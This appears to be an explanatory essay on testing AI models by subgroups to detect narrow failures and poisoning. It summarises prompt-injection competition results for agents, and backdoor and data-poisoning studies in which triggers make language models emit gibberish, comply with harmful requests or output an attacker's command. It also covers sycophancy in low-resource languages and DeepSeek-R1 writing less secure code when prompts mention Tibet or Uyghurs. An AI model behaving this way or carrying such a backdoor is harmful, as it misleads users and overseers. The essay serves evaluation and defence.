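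Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues also counted the behaviours on which each model failed at least once, excluding four from a trial round. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on all 37. Claude Opus 4.5's roughly 60 failures in 12,000 attempts were all on 13 behaviours (35.1%).

Attack success rates also varied with the kind of work, averaging 4.82% for agents using software tools, 3.13% for agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.51% for coding agents. Some models didn't follow this order. Attacks succeeded more often when Gemini 2.5 Pro operated a computer (16.2%) than when it used tools (8.9%), and the same was true of Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% and 0.6%).

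Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so each rate partly reflects where they spent their effort, and a scenario with no successes may have had few attempts. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once and gave attackers more information than they would usually have. They warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says comparisons between models can still help users choose one. This is reasonable, since the ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

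Published attack success rates for a single model can differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on what the evaluator counts. Anthropic's page on prompt injection defences reports the percentage of all attacks that succeeded when an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark of very strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan.

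| Figure for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
| Competition, share of attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition, share of behaviours with at least one success | 35.1% |
| Anthropic's browser test, share of attacks, model alone | 8.0% |
| Same, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

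Newer models resist attacks better, but attack success rates still depend on the setting. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. On a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, 17.8% succeeded on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 16.5% within 15 for the best model from another company. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, the Wilson interval for 0 out of 129 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.9%,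 or about one scenario in 35.

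## Language models that fail on one topic or for one kind of user

Even without hijacking, a language model can fail when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question from a group that the model handles badly. These groups are harder to list than classes of vehicle, because people ask language models about almost anything.

### Groups of prompts

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. A filter function can select prompts by several of their properties, as easily as it selects photographs.

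| What defines the group | Example | Natural comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Questions about vaccines | The same questions put to a reference model |
| Language | Requests in Khmer | The same requests in English |
| Kind of user | Users who mention that they left school early | The same questions from other users |
| Phrase in the prompt | Coding tasks for a client in Tibet | The same tasks with no client named |
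| Kind of harm | Requests for help with making a weapon | The same requests put to a reference model |

An evaluator can change the language, the user or the phrase while keeping the task the same, so a difference in scores has few explanations besides that change. Changing the subject also changes the task, so a lower score on vaccines may only mean that the vaccine questions are harder.

A group based on a kind of harm should be defined by what the user requests. If it were defined by the answer, such as "replies containing false medical advice", the model would fail on every member by definition.

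### Averages inside averages

Developers usually report a language model's ability with a suite of benchmarks, each a fixed set of questions. They average the scores over the questions in each benchmark, then over the benchmarks. Suppose a suite has 20 benchmarks, one of them medical, and 3% of the medical questions concern vaccines. If a model used to get 80% of the vaccine questions right and now gets none, its medical score falls by 2.4 points and its suite average by 0.12 points.

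Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show that a poisoned model's overall benchmark score can rise while its scores on some subjects fall. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, on text giving false capitals for some countries, and tested it on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The poisoned model scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version that had only been through instruction training, but 16 points lower on Global Facts and 15 points lower on Abstract Algebra. Each of those subjects has 100 questions, so the 16-point fall took only about 0.11 points off the total.

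The poison probably did not cause most of this. The two models had been trained differently, and when Tian and Rizoiu compared the poisoned model with one trained on true statements in the same format, the poisoned model's overall accuracy was only 0.31 points lower, which could be chance. Abstract Algebra also fell by at least 10 points in models trained on false statements about the spleen. Continued training seems to have made the models forget some mathematics, whatever the text contained. Scores by subject are good for locating a narrow fall, but attributing the fall to the false content requires a control model trained on a truthful version of the same text.

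### Scoring answers that have no fixed form

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, which either matches the key or doesn't, a written answer can be right in many wordings, partly right, or a refusal. Tian and Rizoiu found that searching replies for the false capital did not work, because one reply can name both the true capital and the false one, so they sorted replies into six categories: true, false in the planted way, self-contradictory, abstaining, some other answer, and invalid. Two annotators who did not know how each model had been trained labelled 660 replies and agreed on 656.

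Answers to direct questions can also misrepresent how a model will use a fact. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with truthfully trained models. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

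Tian and Rizoiu's other experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected versions and 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text. The 15 assertions were spread unevenly across three random seeds (5, 2 and 8 out of 12 answers), and 13 of them answered prompts that didn't mention arson. Some models repeated the story without the number 183, so a test that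 looked only for that number would have missed them.

A test of a topic should include both direct questions about the facts and tasks that rely on them, such as writing a briefing or making a decision. People are the most reliable judges of the answers, but they are slow, so evaluators also use automatic checks and estimate how often those are wrong.

### Poisoned medical models

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulates an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile refers to these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write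 convincing false articles, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with these articles.

Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers about the attacked topics and more harmful answers about medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. When Alber and colleagues reduced the false text to 0.001% of all training tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), over 7% of the answers still contained incorrect information.

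Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper's figures for this smallest attack. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", and the 2,000 articles needed cost $5 to generate. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038 and notes that the study used only one training dataset.

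The 4.8 in the quotation could be percentage points or a relative increase. Assuming the poisoned model's rate was a little over 7%, an increase in points would mean that the clean model's rate was about 2.4% and the poison tripled it, while a relative increase would mean that the clean model's rate was almost 7% and the poison added a third of a point. A p-value of 0.038 would take roughly 170 scored answers per model in the first case and about 50,000 in the second, so percentage points seem more likely. Either way, a p-value just below 0.05 is modest evidence of an effect at the smallest dose, and the larger doses support the general finding better.

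The poisoned models matched the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. This may be because few benchmark questions concern any one attacked topic, though that can't easily explain the results for the larger attacks, which also did harm on other medical subjects. The form of the questions may matter as well. Medical benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and a model may still recognise the right option even if it makes false claims when it writes freely. The results on capitals show a similar gap between two ways of testing the same fact.

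Alber and colleagues checked each answer against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts, after better prompts and further training on instructions failed to repair the models. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 of 85.7%. If the first figure is recall, precision was about 80%, so roughly one in five of the flagged answers was harmless. An evaluator could use such a filter to choose which answers a clinician should read.

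An attacker may not need the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a 2024 experiment that planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights (its internal numbers). The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

The medical study supports testing with open-ended questions on topics that someone would gain from distorting, such as vaccines, and on neighbouring topics. A clean model should answer the same questions for comparison.

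### How many documents an attacker needs

Alber and colleagues estimated that attacking a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Their estimate assumes the attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of some backdoors depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute).

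Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. To test whether the trigger made a model write gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

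Smaller experiments tested other behaviours.

| Models | When the poison entered | What the trigger caused |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Pretraining, the main stage, on a huge body of text | Gibberish |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining resumed from halfway | A switch from English to German |
| Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning, the later stage that makes a model into an assistant | Compliance with harmful requests |

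In each case, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the figure of 250 applies only to the gibberish attack.

All of these are backdoors, so scores on ordinary prompts would not reveal them. Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, and the models nearly always behaved normally. An evaluator who guesses a trigger almost correctly may therefore miss the backdoor.

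A near-constant number of documents may not be enough to spoil a model's answers on an ordinary topic. A made-up trigger phrase does not appear in the clean data, so nothing there contradicts the poison. False claims about vaccines have to compete with a large amount of accurate text, as flipped labels do in the experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, where the dose scaled with the size of the group. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. If the amount of accurate text does matter, the easiest topics to attack are those on which little has been written. Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026), in *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, call these "data voids" and warn that people can exploit them. Common benchmarks are unlikely to cover such topics, so evaluators have to add them.

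To attack a released model, the poison would also have to get through the developer's data collection and filtering, which these experiments don't test. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could place text in public discussion sections of websites, and they offer a method for estimating how much of it would get through.

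The behaviour must also survive fine-tuning on clean data, which Souly and colleagues did not test under realistic conditions. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment by researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic in which it survived. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to work as agents. When a file path contained the word "anthropic", the largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts. But a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt could be as low as 8%. Because the trigger is a company's name, an evaluator could score the prompts that contain it as an ordinary group.

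### Less secure code for a client in Tibet

A phrase in the prompt can also change a model's answers even when no attack has been shown. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The security firm wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases describing the client, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model judged how secure the code was.

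When the prompt had no added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the coding tasks. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

Each combination had 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, where about 48 would be expected. If no phrase had any effect and every combination had a true rate of 19%, at least one of the 120 others would reach 68 or more about 11% of the time, so the Tibet figure is weak evidence by itself. The broader pattern is more persuasive. CrowdStrike says that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and high rates that arose by chance would not be expected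 to fall on related phrases. Its post does not give the combined rate for each of these three subjects, which would have been a better headline number than the rate for one combination.

One annotator checked the judge on 85 answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy (Wilson interval about 82% to 95%). Random errors by the judge would shrink the differences between phrases, but errors that depended on the phrase could create a difference, for instance if the judge marked code as vulnerable more often when it contained a political name. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the work in detail. The vulnerability rate for Falun Gong is not comparable with the others if the remaining tasks were harder or easier than the refused ones, so refusals belong in a separate column.

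CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow Chinese rules on political content may have given some names negative associations that affected unrelated tasks, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

No independent team seems to have repeated the coding test. Lawfare describes CrowdStrike's results, including a baseline of 16% for a Western open model, but did not check them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its method looks for hidden behaviour in a model's activations and ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious they look. For a DeepSeek model, the ranking scored about 0.22, where 1 is perfect and random ordering scores 0.16. Politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out much more clearly in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This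 suggests that such models may process these topics differently, but it is not evidence about the security of their code.

CrowdStrike's design is still worth copying. The company added every phrase to the same 50 tasks, so each task served as its own control, and testing one more phrase took only 250 more answers.

### Answers that depend on the user and the language

An evaluator can make the same substitution for kinds of user by asking a model the same factual questions with different descriptions of the person asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested now-outdated models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It reports that they gave less reliable information to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States, and that some replies were condescending and mocked the way people spoke. The study did not measure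 the effects on actual users. Evaluators should also collect questions in real users' own words, since few people mention their level of education when they ask a question.

A model's failures can depend more on the language of the prompt than on its topic. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measures how often models agree with a user when they shouldn't, in languages with plenty of training text and languages with very little. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, the rate was 18.2 points higher in the least-resourced languages on neutral topics and 19.8 points higher on safety-critical ones, such as illegal activities. In Khmer and Lao, several models agreed with more than 70% of the harmful prompts. Averaging each topic's safety score over languages would have hidden this, and testing every topic only in English would have missed it. Safety evaluations should therefore test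 and score each category separately in each language, at least for the most dangerous categories.

### Where the test items come from

Failure rates on one topic can differ greatly between two sets of test items. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tested how models respond when someone who appears to have authority gives them a dangerous medical instruction. Of about 10 million outputs, 11.7% were potentially harmful. The rate was 8.1% on vignettes (short constructed cases) and 30.0% on a real-world dataset. These rates imply that only about a sixth of the outputs came from the real-world dataset, which is why the overall rate is close to the vignette rate. Adding safety measures cut the rate from 46.6% to 24.5% on the real-world items and from 10.6% to 7.2% on the vignettes. A developer who tested only vignettes would have underestimated both the danger and how much the safety measures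 reduced it.

An evaluator can also group items by what makes the prompt difficult. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 mathematics problems into 4,473 tests by adding paraphrases, typing errors, irrelevant text and other disturbances of increasing severity. The severity at which the four models broke down varied with the type of disturbance, but all four were weak on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise.

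*FailureScope* (2026) groups test items by which models fail on them. Using 2,664 tasks and 18 models, it found 25 groups, most of which mixed items from several benchmarks. The groups overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the pattern of failures predicted fairly well whether a new model would fail an item (an AUC of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing). This could help in a search for attacks, because a model that fails where similar models succeed is worth investigating.

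### Endless topics

No evaluator can test every subject, language and phrase, so any test covers only a sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Suppose there are 10,000 topics and the evaluator tests 300 at random. If the model does well on all 300, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1% of topics. This is useful for judging how common accidental failures are. But if an attacker has made the model fail on exactly one topic, there is only a 3% chance that the sample includes it.

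A random sample of topics is more likely to include a damaged one if the damage spreads, as it did in the medical study and in answers about the bushfires. If poison aimed at one topic also harms 19 related ones, a random sample of 300 topics has a 46% chance of including at least one of the 20. The evaluator must still recognise the damage. Reliably detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2.4% to 7.2% takes about 300 scored answers per model, so testing 300 topics to that depth, with a reference model, would take 180,000 answers. Severe failures need far fewer answers per topic, so it makes sense to search many narrow topics for them and to pool related topics when looking for mild failures.

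Evaluators can also test models on claims spread by a known attacker. The British think tank Demos did this with a foundation linked to a Russian influence campaign, according to Al Jazeera's *إجابات الذكاء الاصطناعي التي تصلك قد تكون "ملغمة سياسيا"*. Demos turned 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles into 600 questions in English, French and German, and put them to five chatbots. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% treated the claims in a way that could help the campaign. The chatbots may have found the claims through web searches rather than in their training data, but users would receive the same answers either way. The result applies only to this campaign, and it is less certain than 3,000 answers would suggest because the 600 questions are variations on 50 claims.

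Some attackers have no motive that an evaluator could use to predict their topics. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding false material to AI systems. It also reports that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An evaluator would probably not have put that claim in a test set, but a template that asks whether each of several thousand public figures is alive, and compares the answers with a trusted record, would have caught the error.

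## From group scores to a release decision

A group score protects users only if it can stop a release. A team that sees a good overall score first will find reasons to excuse a bad group score, so the order of the work matters:

1. Write down which failures would matter and who would gain from them.
2. Before anyone scores the model, fix the groups, a minimum score for each, the number of test items and the rule for deciding.
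3. Have somebody outside the development team choose more groups and keep them secret.
4. Score a trusted reference model on the same items.
5. Report the overall score, every group's score and the worst group's score, with counts and intervals.
6. Investigate every group that fails, and hold the release until the cause is clear.
7. Keep measuring after release.

Homeyer and colleagues recommend much of this for pathology software. Developers should define the intended use, the relevant subsets and the sample size before they collect test data. They should use each test set only once, on the finished product, and keep it undisclosed. Ideally, an independent body runs the test. The recommendations address accidental failures, but the same precautions make an attacker's work harder.

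### An update to the malware scanner

Suppose the vendor of the hypothetical malware scanner has retrained it on six months of new files and wants to replace the current version, which it trusts. The team first lists the failures that would hurt customers most. Missed ransomware is the worst, and gangs would benefit from it, so each large ransomware family becomes a group. False alarms are the next worst. A false alarm on common software would affect many customers, while one on a tool that a small firm wrote for itself could stop that firm's work. The team therefore puts the two kinds of software in separate groups with different minimum scores.

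Because measured scores are uncertain, the rule compares the 95% interval for each group's accuracy with the minimum. A group passes if the whole interval is above the minimum, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. A group also fails if the new version does significantly worse than the current one in a paired test on the same files, at a threshold of 0.05/7 because there are seven groups. Overall accuracy, weighted to match the files that customers scan, may not fall by more than half a point.

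An outside evaluator then adds two ransomware families, C and D, without telling the team. Secrecy makes the test harder to avoid. Suppose an evaluator identifies 40 groups worth checking but can score only ten. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of ten, an attacker can target one of the other 30, which will never be scored. If the evaluator instead draws ten at random in secret for each release, each draw has a 25% chance of including the attacked group, and the chance of including it at least once in five releases is 76%.

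The evaluator must not be able to change a secret list after seeing the results. Homeyer and colleagues recommend hashing test data. A hash is a short fingerprint, calculated from a file, that identifies the contents without disclosing them. The evaluator could publish a hash of the secret groups, minimums and test files before the test, and the files themselves afterwards. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing had changed. A short list is easy to guess, so the evaluator should add a long random string before hashing it.

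The table shows the invented results. A file counts as correct only if the scanner gives it the right label out of the three. The percentage after each group's name is that group's share of the files that customers scan. The "lost, gained" column counts the files that only the current version labelled correctly, then those that only the new version did.

| Group | Minimum | Current version | New version | 95% interval, new version | Lost, gained | Result |
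|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common software (85%) | 97% | 1,960 of 2,000 (98.0%) | 1,974 (98.7%) | 98.1% to 99.1% | 8, 22 | Pass |
| Small firms' own tools (5%) | 92% | 376 of 400 (94.0%) | 380 (95.0%) | 92.4% to 96.7% | 5, 9 | Pass |
| Other malware (8%) | 85% | 900 of 1,000 (90.0%) | 918 (91.8%) | 89.9% to 93.3% | 20, 38 | Pass |
| Ransomware family A (1.2%) | 80% | 184 of 200 (92.0%) | 186 (93.0%) | 88.6% to 95.8% | 4, 6 | Pass |
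| Ransomware family B (0.5%) | 80% | 180 of 200 (90.0%) | 178 (89.0%) | 83.9% to 92.6% | 7, 5 | Pass |
| Ransomware family C, secret (0.2%) | 80% | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 62 (31.0%) | 25.0% to 37.7% | 118, 2 | Fail |
| Ransomware family D, secret (0.1%) | 80% | 36 of 40 (90.0%) | 34 (85.0%) | 70.9% to 92.9% | 3, 1 | Undecided |
| All files, weighted by share | Fall of at most 0.5 points | 97.0% | 97.7% | 97.2% to 98.2% | | Pass |

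Overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 89.0% to 31.0%. The drop on family C lowered the overall score by only 0.12 points. The vendor does not release the update.

The report should include counts because a percentage can't be checked without them. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) reports that one poisoned network labelled 94.87% of ordinary trucks as cars. That is 37 out of 39, and 39 is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the data, so the test set probably held 39 trucks. The interval for that rate is then 83% to 99%. Dahme gives the clean network's rate as "≈0%", without a count. That rate also doesn't show how many trucks the clean network recognised, because it could have given them other wrong labels.

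### Finding the cause

The vendor first examines the errors. Of the 138 files from family C that the new version got wrong, it labelled 130 as harmless and 8 as other malware, so nearly all of them would run on a customer's machine. The vendor then retrains the scanner several times without the new data. Recall for family C stays near 89% in every run, which rules out the random seed as the cause and points to the new data. The vendor searches the new training files and finds 1,500 from family C labelled "harmless", all from one contributor.

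The vendor removes the contributor's files and retrains, whether the contributor is a criminal or has a broken labelling tool. Because the team now knows about family C, that family joins the published groups, with new test files, and the evaluator draws another family to replace it.

Family D needs a different answer because the evaluator could find only 40 files. A test on 40 files would usually detect a fall to 60% but would often miss a fall to 70%. The vendor can collect more files, or a named person can accept the risk in writing.

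After release, analysts label a fresh sample from each group every month, and the vendor scores it with both versions. If both scores fall, the files have probably become harder, for example because a gang has rewritten its program. If only the new version's score falls, the problem is probably in that version. Homeyer and colleagues call for such monitoring throughout a product's life because inputs change as laboratories buy new scanners and patient populations shift. Live files may also contain a backdoor's trigger once an attacker starts to use it.

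### When the test labels come from the attacker

The vendor caught the attack because the test labels were correct. If the same contributor had also supplied the 200 test files from family C, all labelled "harmless", the current version would score 8%, because it labels 178 of them ransomware, 6 other malware and 16 harmless. The new version labels 130 of them harmless, so it would score 65%. The test would show a gain of 57 points even though the scanner's true recall for the family fell by 58.

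If only a fraction c of the test labels are false, and the attacker picked those files at random, then:

measured accuracy = (1 − c) × (share labelled ransomware) + c × (share labelled harmless)

| Test labels that are false | Current version | New version | Apparent change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 31.0% | −58.0 |
| 20% | 72.8% | 37.8% | −35.0 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 48.0% | −0.5 |
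| 80% | 24.2% | 58.2% | +34.0 |
| All | 8.0% | 65.0% | +57.0 |

When half the labels are false, the comparison no longer reveals the attack. A larger test set would not help, because the extra files would be mislabeled in the same way.

The current version has not changed, though, so if its score on family C fell from 89% in the last test to 48.5% in this one, the test set must be different. The new files may be harder, or some of their labels may be false. Separate analysts can check by relabeling a sample. If 5% of the labels are false, a random sample of 50 files has a 92% chance of containing at least one mislabeled file.

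The evaluator also needs to identify the files in family C without using the suspect labels. If the evaluator selects files by label, the mislabelled ones are counted as harmless, and family C shrinks or vanishes from the report. Sorting files by similarities in their code would keep the group together. Comparing each group's file count with its count in the last test would at least show that files had gone missing.

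The best protection is to get the test labels from a different source than the training labels. Homeyer and colleagues recommend this for a different reason, which is that a network can learn quirks of one hospital's slides. They advise taking test images from other hospitals than the training images and having several observers from different institutions label them. Against an attacker, the observers' independence matters more than their number, since five analysts who all work from one tampered list will agree. For malware, a vendor could run each test file on an isolated machine and see whether it encrypts anything.

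Dahme's threat model includes an attacker who can alter the annotation files or the lists that divide data into training and test sets, and rates both as highly exposed to label flipping. Dahme proposes hashing every label and signing the result, so that training stops if any label has changed. This would catch labels edited after signing, but not labels that were already false when a contributor submitted them. Dahme also lists the per-class confusion matrix as a control that catches label flipping. The matrix caught it in an experiment that altered only training labels, but might miss it if test labels were altered.

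### What regulators and published standards ask for

Publishing a model's scores together with the test conditions became a convention after Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model, in 2019. Tomar has since listed nine things that a fairness audit should disclose. According to Tomar, three of them are in no existing standard: how much the result changes when the developer reruns the audit with another seed, whether any of the compared models make identical predictions, and which group is worst off and how often that changes. The first and third of these would be useful in any release report.

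New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, requires published audits to state how many people have no recorded category and where the data came from. The scores it requires are impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different categories, so a tool could select the wrong people in one category and still have a perfect ratio.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write technical documentation. Under *Annex IV* of the Act, this documentation must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It must also explain why the chosen metrics suit the system, include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, and describe how the provider will evaluate the system once it is on the market.

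Deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system, may learn less. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give performance on specific groups only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy and the metrics, but does not mention groups. It also requires measures against data poisoning, "where appropriate". None of these three texts requires providers to look for poisoning in group scores. The groups mentioned are groups of people, so a provider could meet the wording without scoring a type of truck, a ransomware family or a topic.

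These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and the Commission may limit some of the duties for those products where the older law protects people equally well. Systems already on the market come under the rules only after a significant change to their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a design change, even though retraining can let new poison into a model.

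Medical-device regulators asked for results on subsets before the AI Act existed. Homeyer and colleagues reported in 2022 that the US Food and Drug Administration approved its first AI software for pathology in 2021 and then set requirements for similar products. Under these requirements, test sets should allow separate scores for each relevant subset, cover several operators, scanners and clinical sites, and include difficult specimens. The product's labelling should state any limitation of the test data that could make the software fail, such as too few samples from some subset, which is close to reporting family D as undecided. But neither the American nor the European rules of the time specified how diverse a test set must be or how precise its results must be. Many of the AI devices that the FDA had approved had been tested at only a few sites.

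### Objections

Labelling is the main expense. The scanner test used 4,040 labelled files, which would take an analyst about 340 hours at five minutes each. The 640 ransomware files account for only 53 of those hours. A random sample would have needed about 100,000 files to include 200 from family C, so choosing files by group already greatly reduces the labelling. Homeyer and colleagues accept tools that label images semi-automatically as long as people check the results, but reject synthetic images for testing because they simplify the variation in real ones. Their rule of using each test set once would be very expensive for a vendor that updates its model every month. A reasonable compromise is to reuse the files of the published groups for a while and label new files for the secret ones.

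Defining some groups requires sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity or health. Under the European Union's amending law, providers may exceptionally process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data would do. They must restrict access, must not pass the data to other parties, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These conditions are hard to reconcile with a procedure in which an outside evaluator holds the test set and reuses it for each update. The provider may have to run that part of the test itself, with the evaluator supervising. The permission also covers only work on bias, so a provider looking for an attack would have to argue that a model sabotaged against one ethnic group is biased, which seems reasonable. Many useful groups, such as those based on file type, scanner model or cluster, require no sensitive data.

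Tomar's experiments suggest that developers can manage with gaps in the training data. Hiding people's race and sex from the training process changed which fairness method the audit recommended in 37.3% of cases, while rerunning the audit with another seed changed it in 53.8%. But Tomar kept the complete records for scoring the models, so the experiments do not cover gaps in the test data.

Developers may also train to the published groups. Homeyer and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being meaningful once it becomes a target. Some of this training is welcome, since a vendor that collects more training files from small firms to pass the test has probably made a better scanner. It becomes a problem when the vendor improves only on the test files, or neglects anything that isn't scored. Secret groups help with both problems until they are revealed. Explaining a failure to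 the developers reveals the group, so the evaluator needs a supply of new ones.

Basing the release decision on the worst group's score can also lower overall accuracy. When Tomar equalised error rates between groups, only 1.7% of the fairness gains came from models within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. A release rule can avoid much of this loss by setting a minimum for each group and a limit on how far overall accuracy may fall, as the scanner's vendor did. Under such a rule, lowering one group's accuracy never helps another group reach its minimum.

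Delaying the update also does harm, even when the warning is real. If customers scan a million files a day, each day without the update means about 6,450 more false alarms and 1,440 more missed files of other malware, while each day with it means about 1,160 more missed files from family C. The vendor could get most of the benefits of both versions by running them together and treating a file as ransomware if either one does. This would catch 180 of the 200 test files from family C, but it would bring back some of the old version's false alarms.

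This is a good way to release an urgent fix when the failure has an innocent explanation, but not when someone may have poisoned the model. The same person could have planted a trigger that makes both kinds of malware look harmless, and the old version would catch only the ransomware. The vendor should write this option into the rule beforehand, because an attacker could otherwise rely on urgency to get a poisoned update past the group tests.
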